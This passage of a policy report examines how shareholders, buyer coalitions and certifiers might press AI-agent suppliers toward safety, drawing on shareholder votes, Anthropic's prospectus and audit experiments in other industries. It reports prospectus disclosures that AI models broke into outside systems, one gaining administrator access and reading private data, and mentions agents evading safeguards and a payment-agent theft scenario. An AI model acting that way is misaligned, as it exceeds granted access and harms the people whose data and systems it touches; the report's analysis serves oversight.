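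The framework is more useful for sorting disagreements than for measuring danger. Caldecott's draft assessment finds that Anthropic directly touches at least 20 of 45 boundaries, but that count doesn't show how much harm the company does or prevents at each. Investors can ask about an agent's authority before settling all fifteen questions. A "safety first" fund and a "growth first" fund should both dislike an agent that is vulnerable to the two-step theft, even if they may disagree about how much testing is worth the delay.

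### What shareholders have voted on

Shareholder proposals are easier to count than private conversations. The table covers 11 of them, with the share of votes in favour.

| Company and year | Request | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2024 | Report on its use of AI | Over 36% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on its checks for human-rights abuses by users of its AI and cloud services | Over 26% |
| Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, 2026 | Report on how data centres and AI affect climate targets | 18.4%, 7.4% and 6.9% |
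| Alphabet and Meta, 2026 | Assess the risk of improper use of outside data in AI | 12.3% and 10.2% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Make the audit committee responsible for AI oversight | 3.7% |
| Amazon, 2026 | Create a worker-oriented AI advisory council | 0.001% |
| Walmart, 2026 | Report on how AI affects its workers | Rejected |
| Shopify, 2026 | Responsible AI | Rejected |

Glass Lewis, which advises investors on voting, published the figures for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). *Apple Shareholders Stunted* (Grogan-Fenn, 2026) reports the Apple result. The Microsoft result comes from *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a campaign document by Investor Advocates for Social Justice for a similar proposal on the ballot for 8 December 2026. The American Bazaar reported the Walmart vote. Shopify's board had called the proposal at its company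 a "solution in search of a problem", according to *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal* (McLauchlan, 2026).

Shareholders did not ask for a record of agents' permissions or for security tests in any of the 11 proposals. Three concern AI use or oversight in general, at Apple, Shopify and Alphabet's audit committee. The other eight are about climate, data, workers or human rights. The Walmart proposal is the clearest case of investors questioning a company that deploys AI, and they asked about jobs and wages.

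Support for AI proposals at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta has also fallen, from an average of 21.4% in 2024 to 7.6% in 2026. The proposals themselves may partly explain the drop, since their number reached double digits for the first time in 2026 and the later ones may have been less appealing. Glass Lewis attributes the low votes on AI governance to shareholders' reluctance to override a board unless the proponent identifies a clear problem and a sensible remedy. A proposal about agents could meet that test if it cited an actual loss.

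The vote totals understate outside shareholders' support at founder-controlled companies. Meta's founder-controlled shares carry 60.8% of the votes. If all of those votes went against the data proposal, which received 10.2% overall, at least 26% of the other votes were in favour (10.2 ÷ 39.2). The same calculation for Alphabet, where founders have 52.9% of the votes, also gives about 26%, which is still well short of a majority.

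A shareholder proposal for an authority map would have trouble reaching a vote. US companies can try to exclude proposals that micromanage them, as Apple did with one about AI's energy needs, and a request to list what each agent may do is very detailed. A request for a yearly summary of agents' authority and outside tests would probably be harder to exclude.

The process is also becoming less favourable to proponents. The staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) largely stopped reviewing the exclusion of proposals for the 2026 season. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) reports that submissions fell from 951 to about 789, and that only about 7% of the proposals put to a vote won a majority. None of the seven proposals that Amazon tried to exclude that year reached a vote, whereas four of 12 had done so in 2025. In September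 the SEC's chair proposed ending the agency's oversight of the process. CNA's *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026) reports that Microsoft agreed to keep its existing eligibility thresholds, but only for a year.

### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic's stock market listing gave investors a rare chance to question a leading AI developer while it was raising money from them. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft prospectus. It filed publicly on 26 October, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. They were priced at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and closed the first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The sale and a private placement alongside it raised more than $107 billion in total.

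Anthropic's prospectus is much more specific about agents than the shareholder proposals are. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* reports the company's warning that agents working alone for hours or days could delete data, break into other systems and complete financial transactions "before effective intervention is possible". Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had broken into outside systems. In one case, a model gained administrator access, changed settings and read a person's private information.

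Some of the warnings matter just as much to shareholders of Anthropic's customers. Anthropic said that the liability caps in its contracts might not be "enforceable or adequate" for claims over what agents do, and that the law hasn't settled when an agent's action binds the organisation that deployed it. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports both points, citing Reuters. If a retailer's agent orders $2 million of unwanted stock, the retailer, the supplier and Anthropic could all dispute who pays. A shareholder in the retailer could reasonably ask which contract terms would apply, and whether the agent needs to be able to place such an order.

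Risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Length is a poor guide to candour because shareholders find it harder to sue over a risk the company described, which gives companies a legal reason to list everything that might go wrong. An investor who reads that agents might evade their safeguards would still need test results to know how often they do.

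Shareholders can't force Anthropic to publish the tests. Its seven founders control one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that this power extends to shareholder proposals. If every public shareholder voted to publish the tests and the founders objected, the proposal would lose 49.9% to 50.1%. The separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Investing more doesn't necessarily bring more votes, because Anthropic has a class of shares, meant mainly for strategic business partners, that carries no general voting rights, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

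This arrangement could help or hurt safety, because it prevents shareholders from demanding stricter tests but also from demanding that Anthropic skip tests to release a model sooner. The prospectus warns that the company may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for its mission. The people best placed to insist on an authority map are therefore the founders, the directors the trust elects and the board's safety and risk committee, and outsiders have to rely on their judgement.

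Refusing to buy could have had more effect here than usual, because most of the money went to the company rather than to another investor. But a fund that declined to invest $500 million would have withheld less than 0.5% of the total, and other buyers were bidding above the expected price. Many funds also have little freedom to refuse. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an estimate that index-tracking funds would buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year. The Norwegian fund also invests against an index, and Norges Bank Investment Management's *Strategy 28* says the bank will not exclude companies on ethical grounds while the current temporary government guidelines apply.

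### Whether pressure changes conduct

Shareholders have sometimes identified a danger years before it cost a company money. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after resisting shareholder activists who had raised such issues at its annual meetings. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* uses the case as a warning about founders who ignore investors. It suggests that votes achieve little where founders hold a majority, and that the threat of legal liability had more effect. But the Meta dispute is in the news because it ended badly, and a company that quietly fixed a problem after a call from a large shareholder would attract no attention.

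Vote counts miss some successes because proponents sometimes withdraw an AI proposal in return for a company's promise of better disclosure. The most effective proposals may therefore never appear in the results. But a withdrawal can also mean that the proponent gave up, and even a kept promise may change only a page of the annual report.

Research on investor influence can reach opposite conclusions depending on what it measures. Suppose a fund asks 100 retailers by letter to stop any single agent from both editing bank details and releasing payments, and 30 make the change within a year. A study that counts only those changes would report a 30% success rate. But if 22 of 100 similar retailers that received no letter made the same change, the letters probably accounted for only eight of the 30. The effect would be even smaller if the fund had picked retailers that were likely to agree.

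If a second fund buys shares only in retailers that already separate the two permissions, its portfolio will look safer than the market from the first day, though the fund hasn't changed any agents. A researcher who followed those retailers after the purchase might find no improvement. The first fund made a specific request that a retailer could grant in a few weeks, while the second relied on its purchases to send a signal that managers may not have noticed.

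A large fund could measure its influence fairly cheaply. It could write to a random 100 of 200 retailers this year and the rest next year, and have someone check the actual permissions in both groups before the second round of letters. But if the true rates in the two groups were 30% and 22%, a sample of 200 would probably be too small to distinguish the difference from chance. In that case, several funds would have to pool their holdings and agree on the wording of the letter.

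## Shared requirements written by groups of buyers

Customers can also pool their demands, and they have more leverage than most investors because a supplier that doesn't satisfy them loses sales. A group of buyers could agree on one questionnaire, test or set of contract terms for AI agents, which each member could then use in its own purchases.

### Why buyers would act together

Suppose 200 companies want to rent the same payment agent. An outside test of the agent costs $60,000, and each company needs another $10,000 to test its own connections, such as its supplier database. Together they would spend $14 million if each paid for both tests, but $2.06 million, or $10,300 each, if they shared the first. Few small companies would pay $70,000 to test an agent that handles their invoices, so the main benefit of sharing may be that they can get a test at all.

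Small buyers also gain leverage. If 200 companies each pay a supplier $20,000 a year, the supplier won't commission a $60,000 test to keep one of them, but it probably will to keep all 200, which together pay $4 million. The supplier saves work as well, because it can answer one questionnaire instead of 200 slightly different ones.

But each company would prefer the other 199 to pay. A group can limit the results to members who contribute, but that excludes companies that can't afford the fee.

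At present, buyers mostly duplicate each other's work. The *Congressional Briefing* from Fathom, an AI policy non-profit, describes even the most sophisticated adopters as building their controls "largely from scratch, organization by organization".

### What suppliers publish voluntarily

Buyers would have less need to act together if suppliers already published their test results. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for such results for 30 prominent agents and found that most suppliers share very little.

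The sample was chosen from 95 candidates found through searches with language models. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, plan towards a broad goal, choose its own tools and make changes in other systems. It also had to be on public sale or otherwise available, usable without programming, and suitable for general tasks, so an agent that only pays invoices would not have qualified. It also needed some sign of influence, such as heavy search traffic or a developer worth at least $1 billion. The final sample has 12 chat applications, five browser agents and 13 products for automating business workflows.

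Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, using public documents, websites and demonstrations. Each researcher handled particular fields across all 30 agents, and a second researcher reviewed every entry. They wrote "none found" when they could find no public information, and "none" only when they had confirmed that something didn't exist. They counted only information about the agent itself and excluded tests of the underlying model. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

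The AI Agent Index found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields. Its *Further Details* reports that developers had published internal safety results for only five of the 30 agents, and that only seven agents had any public information about third-party testing. Four had safety evaluations specific to the agent: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that develop their own models, whereas most agents in the sample run on another company's model.

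These figures are as of 31 December 2025. Some suppliers have published more since then, including UiPath, which announced its AIUC-1 certificate in 2026. Staufer and colleagues ran no tests themselves, so an empty field doesn't mean that an agent is unsafe or untested. A supplier may show its results to a large bank under a confidentiality agreement. A small company is less likely to get that access, but a group could ask for it on behalf of all its members.

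### A proposal for common contract terms

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks. In response, the opinion article in Observer, written by an adviser to companies, proposed a step that companies could take sooner. The largest banks, health systems and retailers would agree on minimum requirements and write them into their next AI contracts. The right-hand column below applies the proposed terms to the payment agent, with invented deadlines.

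| Proposed term | What it could mean for the payment agent |
|---|---|
| Independent test results relevant to the intended use | An outside tester's report on doctored invoices, as well as general scores for the model |
| Access to evidence after an incident | Logs of every read, edit and payment within 48 hours |
| Corrective action when an agreed control fails | A repair within 30 days and a new test at the supplier's expense |
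| The right to suspend use | The company can switch the agent off until it passes the new test |

Buyers need to agree on access to evidence before anything goes wrong. After a theft, the buyer and the supplier may dispute who pays, and the supplier will be reluctant to hand over logs that could count against it. The buyer's right to suspend the agent gives the supplier a reason to keep its other promises, but only if the buyer has a backup.

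Defining which tests are "relevant" is the hardest part of writing a shared contract, because 200 companies will each connect the same agent to different systems. The group could require tests of the attacks that all members face, perhaps by adopting a standard such as AIUC-1, and leave each member to test its own connections.

Observer also recommends a shared record of AI incidents, modelled on ORX, an association of financial firms. Since 2002, ORX members have pooled anonymised records of losses from causes such as fraud and system failures, using common definitions. Its banking database now holds more than one million events. ORX is good evidence that competitors will share information about their failures if outsiders can't identify them, but the article gives no evidence that the sharing has reduced their losses.

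### What competition law allows

Observer mentions in passing that the agreement must comply with antitrust law. This matters because banks that set joint terms for suppliers are competitors agreeing on how they will buy. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the EU has a similar rule.

The legal risk depends on what the buyers agree to do. If several banks publish a common test, let any supplier take it, and decide separately what to do with the results, the risk is fairly low. It is higher if they promise each other not to buy from any supplier that fails, because a court may treat that as a group boycott. If they also agree on the most they will pay for an agent, they are fixing a price, and a safety purpose is unlikely to excuse it.

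The US Supreme Court considered a similar arrangement in 1961. A gas industry association had refused to give a manufacturer's burner its seal of approval, and gas utilities would not supply gas for burners without the seal. The manufacturer claimed that the tests were not objective and that its competitors had influenced them. The court ruled that these allegations were enough for the case to go ahead. Courts have since become more willing to weigh the benefits of joint arrangements, but buyers would still be wise to use objective criteria, hire an independent tester, give suppliers a way to appeal, and keep their own prices and purchasing plans private.

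These precautions reduce the group's leverage. If each bank decides alone, a supplier that skips the test loses only the banks that choose to refuse it. The common test still makes refusal easier, because a bank can compare the supplier with competitors that took the test.

### The GovAI Coalition's FactSheet

The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments that emerged in 2023, wrote a common questionnaire for AI suppliers called the AI FactSheet. Its 23 open-ended questions cover subjects such as training data, performance and intended use. More than 300 public bodies and hundreds of suppliers have used the FactSheet. The coalition keeps completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, and its reviewers mainly check that the answers are complete, not that they are accurate.

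In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues studied 39 FactSheets that suppliers had submitted by October 2025. Two researchers separately scored the answers from 1 (minimal) to 3 (substantive), using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, and then discussed their disagreements. The team also interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies for 60 to 90 minutes each.

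Suppliers did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, ten the middle one and seven the top one. No supplier got the top score for its performance metrics. Twenty-one reported no performance results, and 18 of these mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, but gave no number.

The numbers suppliers did give were hard to interpret. One supplier claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", but a buyer would also need to know which questions the system had answered and who had judged the answers. None of the reported evaluations used public data, so buyers couldn't repeat them or compare products. In response to the FactSheet's question about responsible use of AI, many suppliers left the field blank, gave a broken link or wrote that the work was still in progress.

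Some suppliers used the space for advertising. One wrote that its product could "revolutionize government operations", and another promised "tireless, and patient support". One supplier answered the question about performance by reporting that its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent. That figure helps an official plan a budget, but it doesn't measure whether the reports are correct.

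The interviews help explain these answers. The registry is public, so suppliers also use it to find customers. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry. Suppliers feared that competitors could obtain their answers through public records requests. Many had built their products on another company's model and could not find out how that company had trained it.

The evidence on how buyers used the answers comes only from interviews. Some officials used a vague answer as a starting point for further questions. Agencies often relied on general certificates, such as SOC 2, to judge a supplier's basic practices. Both officials and suppliers said that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret detailed technical answers, and one official wanted no technical details, only an explanation of how the product would solve the agency's problem. Kuehnert and colleagues did not track purchases,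 so nobody knows whether an agency rejected a product or changed a contract because of a FactSheet.

The interviewees came from organisations already involved with the coalition, and the researchers worked in partnership with its leaders. Suppliers with no interest in disclosure might have written even less. The scores also depend on the researchers' judgement, because the rubric was not designed for this questionnaire. The researchers advise the coalition not to base its quality certification on FactSheets alone, and suggest adding independent audits, pilots and system tests.

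Private buyers could avoid one of these problems by promising confidentiality, since public records laws don't usually apply to them. A group could share the answers among its members without publishing them. But a supplier would still want to make a sale, and it couldn't disclose what the model's developer hadn't told it. JPMorgan Chase's proposed minimum controls for suppliers might help buyers get that missing information.

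Narrower questions would help here, as they would on insurers' forms. The FactSheet asks for a system's "current level of performance", but a group buying payment agents could ask how many of 1,000 doctored invoices led to a payment to the wrong account, who ran the test, and which version of the agent they tested. If the contract included the answers, a supplier that gave a false one would risk a legal claim.

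### The Coalition for Health AI's laboratories

Hospitals planned to share the testing itself through the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit whose members also include technology companies and professional societies. In late 2023, CHAI's leaders proposed a national network of laboratories to check medical AI products before hospitals bought them. Its chief executive, Brian Anderson, envisaged about 30 laboratories and told reporters that two would be running by the end of 2024. In October 2024, about 80 people from member organisations were still discussing who the customers would be, who would pay and how the laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. The plan collapsed in early 2025, but CHAI didn't announce a change of direction until June.

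Anderson now calls the laboratories a misstep. He had expected doctors and nurses to care most about checks before purchase, but found that they cared more about monitoring products already in use. One of the country's best-resourced hospital systems told him it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of AI models. His explanation is plausible, because a test before purchase can't show that a model has later become less accurate on a hospital's own patients. Monitoring is also harder to share than a test, since each hospital must do much of it with its own data.

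Critics gave other reasons. An executive with direct knowledge of CHAI's work, whom Fierce Healthcare does not name, said CHAI had rushed to define practical projects before its members agreed on a goal. Laboratories at academic medical centres would also have raised intellectual property problems. The venture fund a16z and others objected that Google, Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic had too much influence over CHAI, and that large technology companies could use it to control which products reached the market.

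US health officials later made a similar accusation. Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of the health department, described CHAI as a potential "cartel" that could pressure start-ups to join to compete, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*. In October 2025 he and the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates some medical AI, wrote an article saying that CHAI was trying to act as a "quasi-regulatory" body. Anderson replied that its work was voluntary. Microsoft and Amazon left the coalition after the article appeared, but CHAI had given up the laboratories months earlier, so the article can't explain that decision.

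Neither news report mentions a finding by a court or competition authority that CHAI had broken the law, but the worry about start-ups is still reasonable. If a laboratory test cost $200,000, it would take 10% of the annual revenue of a start-up that earns $2 million, but only 0.02% for a company that earns $1 billion. A group of buyers could reduce this disadvantage by charging according to revenue, but it should not take a share of a product's sales, because it would then gain from approving the product. One start-up told Fierce Healthcare that some start-ups had agreed to share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee, but Fierce Healthcare could not establish the terms.

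CHAI kept part of the original idea on a smaller scale through a partnership with BeeKeeper AI, a company that tests heart-failure algorithms from different suppliers on anonymised patient data from two medical schools. This may be why Becker's Hospital Review reports that CHAI has certified two laboratories, even though the national network was never created. CHAI also has a registry of model cards, which are short descriptions of AI products. Becker's Hospital Review's *12 health systems back AI 'nutrition labels'* describes the registry as a way for hospitals to find information and for suppliers to showcase their products. GovAI's registry has the same two purposes, but showcasing products often came at the expense of providing information.

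### PACT AI

The Partnership for Assurance, Credibility, and Trust on AI (PACT AI) is a newer group that includes buyers. Modulos (2026), which sells software for managing AI risk, announced on 26 August that it had joined as a founding member. Denver Health (2026), a hospital system, and NRF (2026), the American retailers' federation, made similar announcements in early September. Observer also lists Mount Sinai Health System as a member.

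PACT AI aims to develop and promote policy, make AI assurance (independent checking of AI systems) more of a profession, and enlarge the market for it. Its director, Bri Treece, who is also a co-founder and the president of Fathom, argues that "every single health system shouldn't have to reinvent the wheel" to find out whether its AI works properly.

PACT AI does not appear to have issued any requirement for suppliers. The founding members' announcements don't commit them to a common test or contract term. Observer described the group in October as "still early", but buyers could meet all three of its aims without making a purchase depend on a test result.

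The members also want different things. Denver Health wants shared ways to evaluate AI, while the retailers' federation emphasises a voice in standards and policy. Modulos would benefit from a larger assurance market whether or not the checks made agents safer. So would SolasAI, which MyChesCo's *SolasAI Joins Coalition to Set AI Assurance Standards* describes as another founding member that sells risk-management software. Buyers want tests that are cheap and hard to pass, but companies that sell assurance have less reason to keep prices low.

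Competing groups could also undo some of the savings. Mount Sinai belongs to PACT AI and has backed CHAI's model-card registry. It is also one of 12 members of a consortium that will evaluate diagnostic AI together with Aidoc, a company that sells it, according to AuntMinnie's *Twelve health systems form Diagnostic AI Consortium with Aidoc*. If each of the three groups writes its own questionnaire, a supplier to Mount Sinai could have to answer all of them.

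## Where the effects of private safety requirements have been measured

Answering questionnaires may not make a supplier safer. No published study appears to have measured this effect for AI agents, but comparable requirements have been tested in other industries. Two randomised experiments, in Bangladesh and India, changed how outsiders checked factories and then measured safety or pollution. In a third study, researchers planted faults in an online shop and bought security scans to see whether it would still be certified.

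### Buyers and safety committees in Bangladesh

In 2013 the collapse of the Rana Plaza building killed 1,134 garment workers. Bangladesh then required factories with 50 or more workers to have a safety committee with equal numbers of workers and managers. The committee had to meet and assess risks at least once a quarter. The government did little to enforce this. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a group of 29 clothing companies and retailers including Walmart, Target and Gap, promised to enforce it on its members' suppliers. The Alliance could bar a factory from selling to any member, and it suspended 179 factories in about five and a half years.

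In *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau (2024) tested whether this enforcement worked in 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers. She randomly chose 41 to enter the Alliance's programme first, and the other 43 joined after the study. At each factory, the Alliance trained four committee members for two days and approved the committee's plan of required activities. For the next six months, the factory had to send evidence within two or three days of each activity, and repeated failure could lead to suspension.

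Researchers visited each factory three times over nine or ten months. They surveyed workers and managers, checked documents and, on the later visits, inspected the production floor. Four factories dropped out. The table shows the results for the period of intensive enforcement.

| Measure | Effect of the programme | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the committee law | Up 0.22 standard deviations | Strong |
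| Safety indicators, such as machine guards | Up about 0.15 standard deviations | Fairly strong |
| Visits to factory clinics | Down 15–16% | Suggestive; 62 factories |
| Officially recorded injuries | Up 25% | Could be chance; 66 factories |
| Job satisfaction and well-being | Down 0.14 standard deviations | Suggestive |
| Wages and employment | Down 1–1.5% | Could be chance |
| Output per hour worked | Up 4–6%, leaving out a factory that partly shut down | Could be chance |

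The standard deviation describes how widely factories differ on a measure. If the measure follows a bell curve, a gain of 0.22 standard deviations moves a factory from the middle to about the 59th percentile. Some individual changes were much larger. By the second visit, 56% of committees in the programme had carried out a risk assessment, compared with 15% of the others.

Recorded injuries probably rose because more of them were reported, not because the factories became more dangerous. Safety committees investigate accidents and encourage workers to report them, so a stronger committee can prevent injuries while adding to the official count. The increase came from minor injuries, which are the easiest to leave out of a register. Clinic visits fell, and they are less affected by changes in reporting because nobody uses the clinics' logs for official injury reports.

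Factories mostly made the cheap improvements. Workers in the programme were 9–18% more likely to use machines with proper guards and to wear the required protective equipment. The building repairs that the Alliance had ordered went no faster, probably because many needed large investments. A company told to make its payment agent safer might similarly remove an unused permission this week and put off rebuilding its supplier database.

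The Alliance's records overstated what the factories had done. Of the 36 factories that had taken part by the second visit, 13 had committees that had never assessed risks, but the Alliance had credited all 13 with an assessment. A couple of these factories had falsified the record, and at a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee. The Alliance's records were wrong for more than a third of the 36 factories even though it asked for prompt evidence, followed up by phone and could suspend factories that did not comply. A buyer that only collects suppliers' questionnaires will probably have records that are at least as unreliable.

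Results also depended on how well managers already ran the factory. Boudreau divided the factories by how often managers met workers to discuss production. Compliance rose by 0.36 standard deviations in the better-managed half and by only 0.08 in the other half, where job satisfaction fell. Safety indicators followed the same pattern, though that difference could be due to chance.

Three or four months after the intensive monitoring ended, the gain in compliance was still about 0.22 standard deviations. The gain in safety indicators had shrunk to about 0.08, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Factories outside the programme had also improved, perhaps because their managers knew their factories would be next, so the true effect may be larger than the measured one.

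The experiment doesn't show whether committees prevent deaths, because nobody died at these factories during the study. The buyers were also enforcing an existing law, soon after a disaster had drawn worldwide attention to their suppliers. Buyers who invent a requirement for AI agents have no such law to enforce. The Alliance helped fund the research but had no right to review or block the paper.

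### Auditors of polluting plants in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, who measures their emissions in three seasons of the year and reports to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 of these plants for two years. They left about half under the usual system and changed four things for the rest:

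- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning the plant.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' earned about $1,050 per audit, and the worst quarter earned about $700.

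For comparison, the engineers also took readings at plants under the usual system and found that auditors there were misreporting on a large scale. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for dust from boilers, while the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, a narrow range where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean, but the engineers found only 19% in that range.

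Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring better firms.

Low audit prices were already a sign of the problem. Plants under the usual system paid about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly $800 to carry out. Some auditors had presumably saved money by not taking the measurements. A buyer of a certified AI agent could make the same check by asking how many hours of expert testing the certification fee would cover.

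Rechecking 20% of readings can deter cheating because an auditor who cheats often is likely to have a false report rechecked. If each false report independently has a 20% chance of being rechecked, an auditor who files ten has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one rechecked. The chance is only 20% for a single false report, so the penalty has to be large enough to deter an auditor who plans to cheat once.

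More honest reports also led to less pollution. About six months after the last audits, plants under the reformed system had average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group, mainly because they released less water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

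The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator rarely took severe action over smaller violations. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases, so an honest report carried little risk for a plant slightly over the limit. Buyers of AI agents could get a similar result if they refuse only the agents that fail a test badly, because suppliers whose agents fail narrowly would have little reason to fix them.

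The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so the contribution of each is unknown. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not randomise that change separately. They also warn that the benefits might fade after two years, for example if the engineers began to collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

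Although this was a regulator's scheme, its lesson about auditors applies to private certification because the conflict of interest comes from who hires the auditor. A Gujarat auditor who upset a plant could lose its business, and an auditor who fails a supplier's AI agent could lose the supplier's. Duflo and colleagues pointed to the same arrangement in financial accounts, food safety and timber, and knew of no market in which the audited party didn't hire the auditor. The supplier also pays under AIUC-1. A single well-known certifier has more reputation to lose than the dozens of small audit firms in Gujarat, but the credit-rating agencies were also few and well known, and that didn't stop conflicts of interest from affecting their ratings.

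The effect on pollution is harder to reproduce through private certification. Gujarat's regulator could order a plant closed, whereas a private certifier can only withhold a certificate, which hurts the supplier only if customers care. The regulator could also impose the new system on plants that disliked it. A certifier could assign auditors at random and pay them from a common fund, but suppliers might then prefer a competing certifier that lets them choose their auditors.

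### Security certificates for online shops

The payment card industry has long had a private security standard. A council formed by Visa, Mastercard and other card brands writes the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which sets 12 broad requirements for anyone who stores, processes or transmits card data. The card brands require banks to comply as a condition of membership, and each bank requires compliance from the shops whose card payments it processes. A shop that can't show it complies may lose its account and with it the ability to take cards.

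The evidence a shop must provide depends on its size. A shop with more than six million card transactions a year needs an on-site audit. Most small shops only have to fill in a questionnaire about their own security and pass a quarterly remote scan, which they buy from a company approved by the council.

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested the scans by building an online shop with 35 kinds of security fault that they could switch on and off. A remote scanner should be able to find 29 of these. The other six concern how the shop stores passwords and card details, which nobody can see from outside. They then ordered scans from six services priced between $250 and $2,995 a year.

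All six services certified the shop while it still had serious faults, such as sending sensitive information over an unencrypted connection. None of the approved companies detected SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the website runs them. Prompt injection is a related attack.

Some of these failures were technical. The researchers also tried four general-purpose security scanners, which missed most of the same faults in the shop's web pages. But some approved services certified the shop even after finding a fault that should have meant automatic failure, such as a database that anyone on the internet could reach. Better software wouldn't fix that, because the services already knew about the fault. They may have been lenient because the shop chooses and pays the scanning company, as plants did under Gujarat's usual system, but the study didn't test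 this.

Rahaman and colleagues also scanned 1,203 real shopping sites with a tool gentle enough not to disrupt them. They found that 94% of the sites breached the standard at least once, and 86% had a breach serious enough that they should have failed. These shares could understate the problem, because a gentle scan has to leave out some tests.

The study doesn't show that the standard is useless. Shops might be even less secure without it, and the study didn't cover the audits that large merchants undergo. But audits don't guarantee security, since the retailer Target was officially compliant when criminals stole the details of 40 million cards in 2013.

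Buyers of AI agents could copy the method at modest cost. They could build a payment agent that allows the two-step theft, submit it for certification and see whether the testers notice. Planted faults can also help estimate how many real ones remain. If a tester finds 24 of 30 planted faults, or 80%, and also finds eight real ones, the agent probably has about ten real faults (8 ÷ 0.8), two undiscovered. This assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. They may be harder to find, because they can include kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant.

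### Safer firms seek certificates

Because the card standard covers every shop that takes cards, researchers have no similar shops without it for comparison. Voluntary certificates leave plenty of uncertified firms to compare with certified ones, but the uncertified firms may be less careful to begin with. This selection bias affects any comparison of injuries at sites with and without a workplace safety certificate, such as one for OHSAS 18001.

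A study of whether certification reduces injuries needs injury records from before certification, because the certified sites may already have been safer. In an invented example, certified sites have 2.8 injuries a year per 100 workers and uncertified sites have 4.0, so the certificate appears to cut injuries by 30%. If the certified sites had 3.2 injuries per 100 workers before they applied, and the others already had 4.0, two-thirds of the gap existed before certification. The certificate can then account for at most the fall from 3.2 to 2.8, or 12.5%.

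Even a comparison of changes over time can mislead. A site may apply for a certificate after an unusually bad year, and its injuries would probably have fallen anyway. Another site may hire a good safety manager who both reduces injuries and suggests the certificate.

Drawing lots avoids most of these problems, because chance decides who meets the requirement first. A certifier of AI agents with more applicants than it can test could draw lots for places in the queue, then give the same hostile tests to the agents it has certified and to those still waiting.

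Researchers can also compare firms that narrowly passed an audit with firms that narrowly failed, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. Boudreau cites a study by Amengual and Distelhorst that used this method on Gap's suppliers and found that a failing grade improved compliance if Gap also threatened to reduce its orders. The method would work poorly for AIUC-1 because suppliers fix their agents and retest them until they pass, which leaves few narrow failures to study.

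Even a fair measurement of a voluntary certificate's effect could overstate the effect of a compulsory one. In Bangladesh, the better-managed factories gained most from the same programme. If well-run suppliers are also the ones that seek certificates, the effect has been measured only on them, and buyers who demand the certificate from every supplier may see less improvement in the rest.

### The features that went with better results

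The table lists the features that the three studies support and a possible equivalent for the invented company's payment agent.

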